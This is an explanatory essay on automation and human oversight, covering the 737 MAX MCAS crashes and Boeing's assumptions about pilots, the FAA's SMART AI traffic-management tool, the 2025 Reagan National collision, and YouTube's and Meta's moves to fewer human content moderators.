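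Boeing also assumed in its safety analysis that pilots could handle an MCAS failure without knowing about MCAS, because they would recognise it as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had already trained for. The procedure is to hold the column firmly, turn off the autopilot and automatic thrust, cut the power to the stabiliser motor with two switches, and trim by hand. But Indonesian investigators concluded that Lion Air's pilots had never learned how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction, according to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

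### Two Lion Air flights in the same aircraft

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and nobody detected this during installation.

When the aircraft took off for Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of an approaching stall, and it kept shaking for the whole flight. The captain's instruments also showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's. After the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down several times, and the pilots trimmed it back up. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit suggested cutting the power to the trim motor. The captain did so, then restored the power, but the problem returned almost immediately and he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

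The third pilot did not have to fly the aircraft, run checklists or talk to controllers. That may have helped him see the problem, just as participants in the 1993 complacency experiments caught failures better when monitoring was their only task.

The captain told an engineer in Jakarta about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but the crew did not report the shaking control column or their use of the cut-off switches. These omissions made it harder for the mechanics and the next crew to respond correctly, according to the Indonesian findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

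The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as Lion Air flight 610, with the same false readings. After MCAS first pushed the nose down, the crew extended the flaps, which kept MCAS off for almost two minutes. Nobody had told the crew that MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted, and they retracted the flaps again.

Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain kept trimming it back up. The first officer needed more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed. While working through it, he also had to answer an air traffic controller, who gave the crew six heading instructions in under four minutes. The checklist dealt with the false speed readings but could not stop the stabiliser from moving. Neither pilot identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser.

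The captain then asked the first officer to take the controls, apparently without explaining how much trimming it took to keep the aircraft level. In the last minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 23 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. Near the end he was pulling on the column with a force of 93 pounds. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

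### Ethiopian 302

On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa, reading about 59 degrees higher than the right one. Unlike the Lion Air crews, the Ethiopian pilots had access to information about MCAS. After the first crash, regulators had required airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for handling uncommanded stabiliser movement but had not required formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

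When the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, moving the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain pulled back hard on the column but trimmed up for only two seconds. He fully countered the second push, but the stabiliser was still at 2.3 units, strongly nose-down, when the crew cut power to its electric trim motor.

With the power off, the pilots could trim only with the hand wheel. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the wheel impossible to turn, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). They kept the nose up for about two and a half minutes by pulling on the column.

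About half a minute before impact, the pilots apparently restored the power and briefly pressed the thumb switches. A longer press might have raised the nose further. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

The crew identified the right switches but used them too early. They needed to trim the nose back up first, while the electric motor could still do it. Boeing's instructions were brief, and AviationPros reports that they did not mention that MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted.

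### What Boeing assumed about pilots

To have an aircraft certified, a manufacturer must assess how dangerous each possible failure would be. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it could make the aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload. Either of the more serious ratings, "hazardous" or "catastrophic", would have required stronger safeguards.

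The "major" rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls, take "immediate action" to trim away the extra force on the column, and follow the memorised procedure if necessary. A full MCAS push lasted only about ten seconds, so "immediate" meant within seconds. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

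Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would react to MCAS. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers didn't simulate a faulty sensor, so the column didn't shake and there were no alerts about speed or altitude.

In the real failures, pilots had to choose between several procedures. The table shows three of the signs and the responses pilots had learned.

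| Sign | What it normally means | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking control column | The aircraft is close to a stall | Turn off the autopilot and automatic thrust, then gently lower the nose |
| Speed readings disagree | At least one reading is wrong | Turn off the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight director, then set a known nose angle and thrust |
| Nose-down trim that nobody commanded | Runaway stabiliser | Turn off the autopilot and automatic thrust, cut the power to the stabiliser motor, then trim by hand |

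The false stall warning was a cue to lower the nose just as MCAS was about to push it dangerously low. Unlike the "continuous" runaway in Boeing's analysis, MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed and then started again, so a pilot could easily think he had fixed the problem.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would", according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

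The board made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the agency to make Boeing and other manufacturers reconsider any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to a failure. The manufacturers should take into account every alert the failure could cause, and improve the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. The board also asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators to the problem.

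The NTSB's other recommendations were more general. It wanted the FAA to develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses and then build those methods into certification. It also wanted the FAA to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent, and then require aircraft to have them. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found existing methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory.

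### Would better-trained pilots have coped?

The Ethiopian investigators' final report, published in December 2022, named MCAS as the only probable cause of the second crash. US and French investigators agreed that MCAS had played a major role but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance. NTSB (2022) published its comments separately because the Ethiopian authorities had not included them, and France's BEA did the same. Both agencies also rejected the suggestion that a production defect had caused the sensor to fail, and thought a bird had probably hit it.

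In comments published with *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, BEA focuses on what the crew did before MCAS activated. When the column began to shake, the captain should have left the autopilot off and disconnected the automatic thrust. Instead, he tried three times to engage the autopilot. On the third attempt it engaged for 33 seconds and lowered the nose to gain speed, because the faulty sensor had produced a false minimum speed. The crew never reduced thrust, even when the overspeed warning sounded.

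All three procedures in the table include turning off the automatic thrust. If the crew had followed any of them and then reduced power, the aircraft would have flown more slowly and they might have been able to turn the trim wheel. According to Aviation Week, the NTSB also thought that appropriate crew management could have saved the aircraft even after MCAS activated.

BEA also criticised the training. The airline had distributed Boeing's instructions only through an electronic system called Logipad, which could not show whether pilots had read and understood them. The first officer, who had 361 hours of flying experience, seemed overwhelmed from the moment the control column began to shake. Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air pilots had weaknesses in manual flying, checklist use and communication that had already appeared in their training. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019)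 reports that the investigators regarded Boeing as the catalyst for the disaster but concluded that the crash would not have happened without other factors.

Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died on flight 302, argues that no aircraft should crash because one sensor fails, and that the procedures are so complicated that pilots are bound to get something wrong, and then everyone blames them. The Ethiopian captain was experienced, with 8,122 flying hours, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. But his training on the differences between the MAX and earlier 737s had been computer-based.

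The strongest evidence for de Luis's side is that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely cut the power only after MCAS had pushed the nose down several times, and they had help from a third pilot who would not normally be in the cockpit. Clint Balog, an expert on human performance in aviation, told the Daily Herald that some pilots stay focused through almost any number of warnings. A safety assessment also has to account for pilots who lose focus as warnings accumulate.

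A simple calculation shows how much Boeing was relying on pilots:

crash rate from the fault = rate of the fault × share of crews who fail to recover

FAA guidance allowed a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "catastrophic" one only about once in a billion. If the sensor fault occurred as often as the guidance allowed for a major failure, crashes would stay within the catastrophic limit only if no more than one crew in 10,000 failed to recover. Even if training enabled 95% of crews to recover, the crash rate would be 500 times that limit.

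The actual rate of such sensor faults may have been lower. The three known flights are also a poor sample for estimating how often crews would fail, because a crew that recovered easily might never have reported what happened. But even if another 100 crews had recovered without reporting it, two failures in 103 would still be nearly 200 times the acceptable rate in this example. Better training might have saved both aircraft that crashed, but it could not have made the original design safe enough.

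### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months after the second crash, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS and the FAA approved new training.

MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they disagree too much. It also pushes the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot keep the nose up with the control column alone. Pilots must complete simulator training that covers MCAS before they fly the MAX. An alert that had not been working on the Lion Air aircraft now appears when the sensors disagree.

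With only two sensors, the computer can detect a disagreement but can't always identify which sensor is wrong. Shutting off MCAS is still safe, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The limits on MCAS also give them more time to respond if both sensors are wrong in the same way. The new design therefore relies far less on the crew diagnosing the problem quickly and correctly.

Pilots still have to deal with the other effects of a faulty sensor, which can include a shaking control column and conflicting speed readings. Boeing can justify relying on pilots to handle these effects only if it tests ordinary crews with all of those warnings active, as the NTSB recommended.

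## Air traffic staff working with AI advice and automatic alerts

Traffic managers plan the flow of flights hours ahead, for instance by holding departures or sending flights around a storm. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart minute by minute by telling pilots where to fly. In September 2026 the FAA, which runs American air traffic control, began giving traffic managers proposals from an AI system. Controllers have long worked with automatic conflict alerts from conventional rule-based software, which warn that two aircraft are getting too close.

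Traffic managers have more time to correct a mistake than controllers do. If a traffic manager accepts a poor route, a flight may arrive late or a stretch of airspace may get crowded, but controllers still keep the aircraft apart. A controller who misjudges an alert may have only seconds to correct the mistake.

### How SMART proposes a reroute

The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes an AI system that analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints to predict traffic before flights depart. The system updates its forecasts during the day and can recommend a different route or departure time. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes SMART as predictive AI, unlike the generative AI that drafts doctors' notes.

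FAA specialists in Washington check each proposal and forward it to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends it to the local air traffic facility. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that managers there decide whether to use it. An Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) says local controllers decide, but the FAA's own statement, in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, refers to "local leadership". The controller who handles a rerouted aircraft may therefore have had no say in the reroute.

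SMART began limited operations on 21 September 2026 around Washington's three main airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. The FAA then added its control centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami. On 10 November it announced it was extending the system to all 22 centres that manage high-altitude traffic across the country.

Officials and the company that built SMART both say that people make the decisions. "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America," Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch, as quoted in FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, said "the machine never makes a decision", according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. His company built SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract and had already sold a similar tool to airlines.

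Those statements describe who has the authority to decide. The radiologists and other doctors in the experiments on wrong AI advice also had that authority, and many still followed the advice. Whether traffic managers do better depends on what they can see and how much time they have.

### Recognising a bad proposal

To judge a reroute, a traffic manager needs to see the original route beside the new one, the forecast that prompted the change, and how old the data are. She also needs to know whose airspace the aircraft will enter, because a route that saves one flight ten minutes may add traffic for a controller who is already busy. SMART's data include staffing levels, but a local manager may know things they leave out, such as that a controller on duty is exhausted after a week of overtime.

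If SMART fails to predict congestion, it makes no proposal for the manager to reject. She can avoid that omission error only if she has another source of information and a reason to keep checking it.

Three levels of review may also add less protection than they seem to. If each level catches half of the bad proposals and the reviewers judge independently, one bad proposal in eight gets through. If the reviewers have only the same forecast to go on, the second and third may miss whatever the first missed, letting close to half through. Local managers are the most likely to have independent knowledge, but they see a proposal only after two other groups have passed it.

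Before the FAA chose a builder, three companies made computer models of the national airspace. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said these represented how the airspace works "at about a 96% confidence level", according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA Administrator*, but he did not explain there what the figure measured. A model can match ordinary traffic closely and still be wrong on stormy days, when managers most need it. Knowing how often SMART's forecasts are wrong in each kind of weather would help managers more, because they could then judge how much to trust a given forecast.

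A manager must also be free to reject a system's advice. A transcript from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), dated four months before SMART's launch, contains an allegation that an air traffic employee was removed from duties and faced retaliation after saying that conditions were unsafe for using a tool. The allegation is unproven and concerns a different situation, but if it is true, colleagues who heard about it would have a reason to accept doubtful advice from any system.

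### The first results

By 10 November, according to the FAA, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help. On average, each one saved ten minutes and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours saved in total. In the agency's most striking example, a flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes, according to Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*.

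These results include neither an acceptance rate nor an error rate. If each rerouted flight came from one proposal, the 180 flights could be 90% of 200 proposals or 10% of 1,800. An acceptance rate alone would be hard to interpret, because 90% could mean that the advice was excellent or that nobody examined it closely. The average saving leaves out any delay the reroutes caused to other flights, and it depends on an estimate of how long the original routes would have taken.

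The FAA could learn more from an independent audit of a random sample of accepted and rejected proposals, comparing each forecast with the weather and traffic that followed. The audit should also cover congested periods for which SMART proposed nothing.

### Objections to the launch

Don Beyer, a Democrat whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, objected on the day of the launch. He said he had learned that controllers had not helped design SMART or been trained on it before it went into use (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026). He asked the FAA to suspend the system until controllers' feedback and independently verified stress tests had shown it to be safe.

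The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it could not judge SMART's effect on the workforce because it had not been involved in the tool's "design, testing, or implementation", according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. Nelson points out in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers* that the union's lack of involvement does not mean nobody tested the tool.

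Buckendorf says that SMART is for traffic managers and that controllers will go on separating aircraft as before. That answers the fear that software will direct aircraft, but controllers still have to handle the traffic that the new routes create. They are well placed to report when a reroute that looks efficient nationally keeps causing trouble in one area.

By 2 October, Beyer had had "a good conversation" with Bedford that eased some of his concerns, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. He may have had good reasons to feel reassured, but a private conversation gives other people no test results to examine.

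A week later, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the initial rollout, citing concerns about safety testing, controller training and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*). They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART had to meet before it went nationwide. The FAA announced the national extension 50 days after the launch. If the evaluation began at the launch, it still had 40 days left.

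AVweb reports that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. According to Davis, officials have said that phased testing, staff training and assessments took place before the expansion. The lawmakers had asked for details behind such assurances, including what result would have stopped the rollout.

### The conflict alert before the 2025 collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The crash shows what can happen when a busy controller gets a type of warning that has usually been harmless, although it did not involve AI.

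The controller was relying on visual separation, in which pilots keep another aircraft in sight and stay clear of it themselves. Investigators found the helicopter's crew were not looking at the correct jet, according to The Washington Times (2026). A conflict alert went off in the tower when the converging aircraft were still 1.6 miles apart, according to the aviation site AeroXplorer's *100% Preventable*. The controller told the helicopter to "pass behind" the jet but did not issue a safety alert, the formal warning that two aircraft are too close.

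His instruction suggests that he knew the aircraft were near each other and thought the helicopter could still avoid the jet. According to NTSB (2026) staff slides for the agency's January 2026 board meeting, he may have thought so because controllers at the airport often used visual separation and it had repeatedly worked. He therefore expected the helicopter to stay clear, which made it harder to notice that it wasn't, especially under a high workload. This resembles complacency, except that he was trusting pilots instead of a machine.

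The alert, one of nearly half a dozen in the tower that evening, gave the controller little reason to change his mind. The NTSB slides describe conflict alerts as common at the airport and raise the concern that controllers had become desensitised to them. Visual separation probably makes nuisance alerts more frequent, because it allows aircraft to fly close together when their pilots can see each other. A controller who heard five alerts on each of 200 shifts would hear 1,000 a year, and almost all would end safely.

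The alert also looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was. An alert that grew more prominent as a collision became more likely would help controllers pick out the dangerous cases without sending pilots many unnecessary warnings.

Workload also made the decision harder. One controller was handling both the helicopters and the aircraft using the runways, jobs that two people can do separately. According to AeroXplorer, he had to deal with 12 aircraft in two minutes, an average of ten seconds each. The NTSB listed the workload of the combined positions among the causes of the crash, along with the lack of any process for assessing risks in the tower as they arose. The House Transportation Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7613* (2026) restates these findings.

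The NTSB did not put the main blame on the controller. Its final report, as described in Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026), lists a wide range of causes, including the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to act on warnings about the risk of a collision, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. A formal safety alert might have saved both aircraft, but only at the last minute, after the FAA had allowed the danger to persist for years.

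The House amendment would set up a task force to improve the conflict alert system. It also covers limits on controllers' time at a position, their training in visual separation, and records of when a tower combines positions. Better alerts would not be enough if towers kept giving one controller too many aircraft to handle.

The collision also shows how traffic management affects controllers' work. The NTSB found that an unsustainable arrival rate and airlines' scheduling practices had regularly strained the tower's staff and reduced safety over time. An airport can stay within its hourly limit and still have too many flights arriving within the same ten minutes. SMART could help controllers by spreading those flights out. But the FAA also promises in its fact sheet that SMART will create capacity for new airlines and cargo operators, and if airlines fill the gaps with more flights, controllers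 may be just as busy.

### Testing controllers with automated advice

Some experimental systems tell the controller how to resolve a conflict, for example by turning one of the aircraft. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Strategic Conformance*, tested how 16 controllers responded to such advice in a simulator. They first recorded how each controller resolved conflicts, then later presented solutions as if an automated system had produced them. Some were the controller's own earlier solutions, disguised, and others were different but workable solutions from a colleague.

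Controllers accepted their own disguised solutions more often, rated them more highly and responded to them faster. Acceptance therefore depended partly on whether the advice resembled what the controller would have done. This preference is sensible when a controller has only seconds to check a solution, because a familiar one is easier to verify. But it means a high acceptance rate would not show that a system's advice was better than the alternatives, since controllers might reject a good solution because it was unusual or accept a bad one because it looked familiar. The experiment does not show how often controllers would catch a dangerous solution, because all of the advice in it was workable.

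In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts in simulated traffic. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict better without it. British screening radiologists showed the same pattern when AI missed a cancer, so the effect is less likely to be specific to medicine.

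### The European levels and proposal

EASA, the European aviation regulator, sorts aviation AI into three levels by how much the software does. At level 1, assistance, it provides information or suggestions and a person decides. At level 2, human-AI teaming, it can also make and carry out decisions while a person directs or supervises it and can override it. At level 3, advanced automation, it acts with little or no human supervision.

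SMART, as the FAA describes it, would fit level 1. A system that sent new headings to aircraft while a controller watched would fit level 2, and the controller would need to notice a bad instruction before the pilots had followed it for long. The levels describe how the organisation has divided the work, so a manager who reviews SMART's proposals only nominally would still be using a level 1 system.

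In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first proposed set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers AI levels 1 and 2 and builds on EASA's 2024 guidance. In that guidance, EASA asks developers to work out which outputs need an explanation, how detailed it should be and when the user should get it. Timing matters because a traffic manager planning the afternoon has time to read several reasons for a reroute, while a controller with two converging aircraft does not.

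The guidance also calls for monitoring whether the AI is still operating in the conditions it was designed for and performing as expected. For instance, if a warning showed that the day's weather was unlike anything in SMART's training data, a manager would know to be more sceptical. To override the AI, a person needs the means to intervene and enough understanding of the situation to do so safely. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight has similar aims.

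Public consultation on EASA's proposal closed in February 2026. The proposal is not binding until EASA adopts a final text, and the agency planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. The FAA would not have to follow the specifications even if they were adopted. It both operates American air traffic control and regulates its safety, so it sets the standards that SMART has to meet.

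## YouTube and Meta with fewer human reviewers

Air traffic controllers direct every aircraft in their airspace, whatever the software advises. Large platforms receive too many posts for people to make every decision, so software makes most moderation decisions alone and people review a fraction of them. YouTube suddenly had to reduce that fraction in spring 2020, when its reviewers had to go home because of the pandemic. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that it would voluntarily reduce the fraction its reviewers check.

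### How a post reaches a reviewer

A classifier scores each post by how likely it is to break a rule. The platform automatically removes posts with very high scores, sends those with intermediate scores to a reviewer, and leaves the rest up unless a user reports them. Users can usually appeal a removal. If the removal was automatic, the appeal may be the first time a person looks at the post.

According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), human reviewers clear millions of videos each quarter that the company's software has wrongly flagged. YouTube also uses their decisions to train the software.

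Suppose 10,000 posts get middling scores and 7,500 of them break the rules. Reviewers who made no mistakes would remove those 7,500 and clear the other 2,500. Without reviewers, the platform could remove all 10,000, including 2,500 harmless posts, or leave them all up, including 7,500 violations. It could also set a cut-off score within that range, but moving the cut-off to reduce one kind of error would increase the other.

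### YouTube in spring 2020

With few reviewers available, YouTube let software remove more videos without review, knowing that some would be harmless. Removing only the videos that reviewers could check would have left more harmful ones up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 in a quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

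| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube tried to limit the damage to people who post videos. It assigned extra resources to appeals, and it stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a channel) for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident that a video broke the rules.

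### What the appeals can show

YouTube later judged that 1.4% of its removals in the second quarter were wrong. That figure is a minimum because users appealed fewer than 3% of removals. As with insurance denials, the possible range is wide. Even if YouTube decided every appeal correctly, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 98.6%.

The change between the quarters is more informative. If the first quarter's 5.6 million removals had recurred in the second, with the same number of appeals and the same results, the other 5.8 million removals would account for 159,000 appeals and about 120,000 reinstatements. That 75% success rate on appeal strongly suggests the additional removals were less accurate than the usual ones. It does not mean that 75% of the additional removals were wrong, because users with a good case have the most reason to appeal.

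Many users had little reason to appeal even a wrongful removal. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, 42% of the removed videos had no views and another 24% had ten or fewer, so some owners may never have noticed the removal. YouTube also issued fewer strikes, which gave users less reason to appeal in a quarter when it was probably making more mistakes. This may help explain why the share of removals appealed barely changed while the success rate of appeals doubled.

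Wrongful removals could therefore far outnumber reinstatements. Reviewers normally cleared millions of flagged videos a quarter, and in spring 2020 software may have removed many videos that reviewers would have cleared. If one million of the 11.4 million removals were mistakes, YouTube corrected fewer than one in six of them.

The episode is a poor natural experiment for measuring what reviewers contribute, because YouTube lost reviewers and lowered its thresholds for removal at the same time, and either change could have increased wrongful removals. The pandemic may also have changed what people uploaded. The software was several years older than the language models Meta now uses, so its error rate is weak evidence about theirs.

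Appeals also provide no information about harmful videos that stayed up. Some of the detection rates that platforms publish have the same gap, because they exclude material that nobody found. YouTube's software was the first to detect 95% of the videos the platform removed that spring. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and says it detected over 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026).

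### Meta's plan of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI to enforce its rules "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the company has long paid firms such as Accenture to review posts, and that the new tools use language models. Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to compare each system with its most experienced reviewers and to use it only if it consistently does better than current methods.

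Meta's performance figures come from its own tests and have not been verified by outsiders. The company says the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. It also says user reports of impersonation fell by over 80% for the most impersonated celebrities.

The average improvement is much smaller. In internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Software with a lower error rate can still make more errors if it checks more posts. If reviewers make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, software that makes 13% fewer will make 87 in 1,000 decisions and 174 in 2,000.

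Meta had also been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Test results for Gemini may not apply to Muse Spark, so Meta would need to repeat the tests.

heise online reports that language models had replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta by June 2026, and that Meta aimed to raise this share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) attributes the 50% figure to Meta itself. The 90% in that title refers to staff, but the target heise describes covers only some kinds of review tasks. Sources told the Financial Times that the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's AI investments, but Meta denies that this is the motive.

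Meta says people will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to law enforcement. In its announcement, it says more loosely that people will "play a key role" in these decisions, which could be true even if software rejected most appeals before anyone saw them.

### The case for using language models

Software can respond to a sudden event faster than a company can hire and train reviewers. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and that it can increase capacity in any of them when needed. This could help users whose languages few reviewers speak. But the systems may not judge content accurately in every language they cover, and a 13% average improvement could include worse results in languages with fewer speakers.

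Software can also combine signals that a reviewer might see only one at a time. In one of Meta's examples, someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each action looked harmless on its own, but the software identified the combination as a likely account takeover.

The strongest argument for using fewer human reviewers may be that it spares people from spending their working days looking at violent and sexual material. That would be worthwhile even if the software were no more accurate. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks better suited to AI. Still, people who depend on this kind of work may be worse off without it. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that over 1,000 Kenyan annotators, who label data, lost their jobs when Meta ended a contract in February.

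### Context and the loss of auditors

Older classifiers struggled with satire and changing slang. Language models are supposed to do better. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that one insider said the models still remove or hide harmless posts, and that there is too little oversight for such a rapid rollout. Staff have also complained that Meta lacks adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

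Automated judgements can vary with wording, as an international database of AI incidents unintentionally illustrates. In the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), software assessed five news articles that covered Meta's change with different emphases. It labelled the change a potential hazard in three cases, an incident that had already caused harm in another, and only background information in the fifth.

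A longer-term problem is who will check the models. Meta trained them partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Rules and slang change, so it will need new human decisions to train and test the models. The company says it will strengthen its own team of experts, but today's experienced reviewers learned by judging large numbers of ordinary posts. Future experts may not get that practice, a worry Bainbridge also had about operators of automated plants.

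A single overall audit of removals does not require many people. Estimating an error rate of about 9% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires re-examining about 3,150 randomly chosen removals (1.96² × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.01²). Doing this separately for 80 languages would take about 250,000 checks by people fluent in those languages. Missed violations are even harder to find because they are rare. If 0.07% of posts break a rule, a random sample of 100,000 posts would contain only about 70 violations.

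Meta also uses AI to check its AI. The New Indian Express reports that the company runs automated sweeps for child exploitation material that earlier systems missed and uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses in its safety systems. These methods can cover far more material than human auditors, but the checking software may make the same mistakes as the moderation software.

### Results by mid-2026

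Meta's best published measure of wrongful removals is "enforcement precision", the share of all removals that were correct. It includes removals that nobody appealed, so it avoids the main weakness of YouTube's figures, but it still depends on who decides which removals were correct.

In the third quarter of 2025, precision, the share of removals that were correct, was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram (Meta, *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). By the end of June 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram (Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026). Wrongful removals therefore fell from as much as 13% of all removals to about 8% on Instagram, but changed little on Facebook.

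Language models may have caused some of that improvement, but Meta was already trying to reduce mistakes in other ways. In January 2025 it decided to focus automated enforcement on severe violations and to review milder ones only after users reported them, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. Later that year, it still described "more targeted deployment of automated systems" as part of the trend.

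A small error rate can still mean many mistakes. Meta said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items on its platforms in the third quarter of 2025. Even 0.01% would be 10 million mistakes for every 100 billion items. A software fault can also cause more mistakes than any single reviewer could. In the next quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

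Meta's prevalence estimates also matter because precision does not measure how much harmful material the company missed. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models for the fall. Violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

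Both explanations are plausible, but Meta was also changing how it measured prevalence. In March it said its next reports would reflect the use of AI in these measurements. Changes to reviewers' training and procedures had already made nudity on Instagram appear to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. That apparent rise was about as large as the fall on Facebook that Meta now credits to language models, so a change in measurement could account for much of that fall.

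### Appeals against account bans

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) draws on New York Times reporting and describes the appeal as automated.

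Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn. None of this worked until the newspaper intervened.

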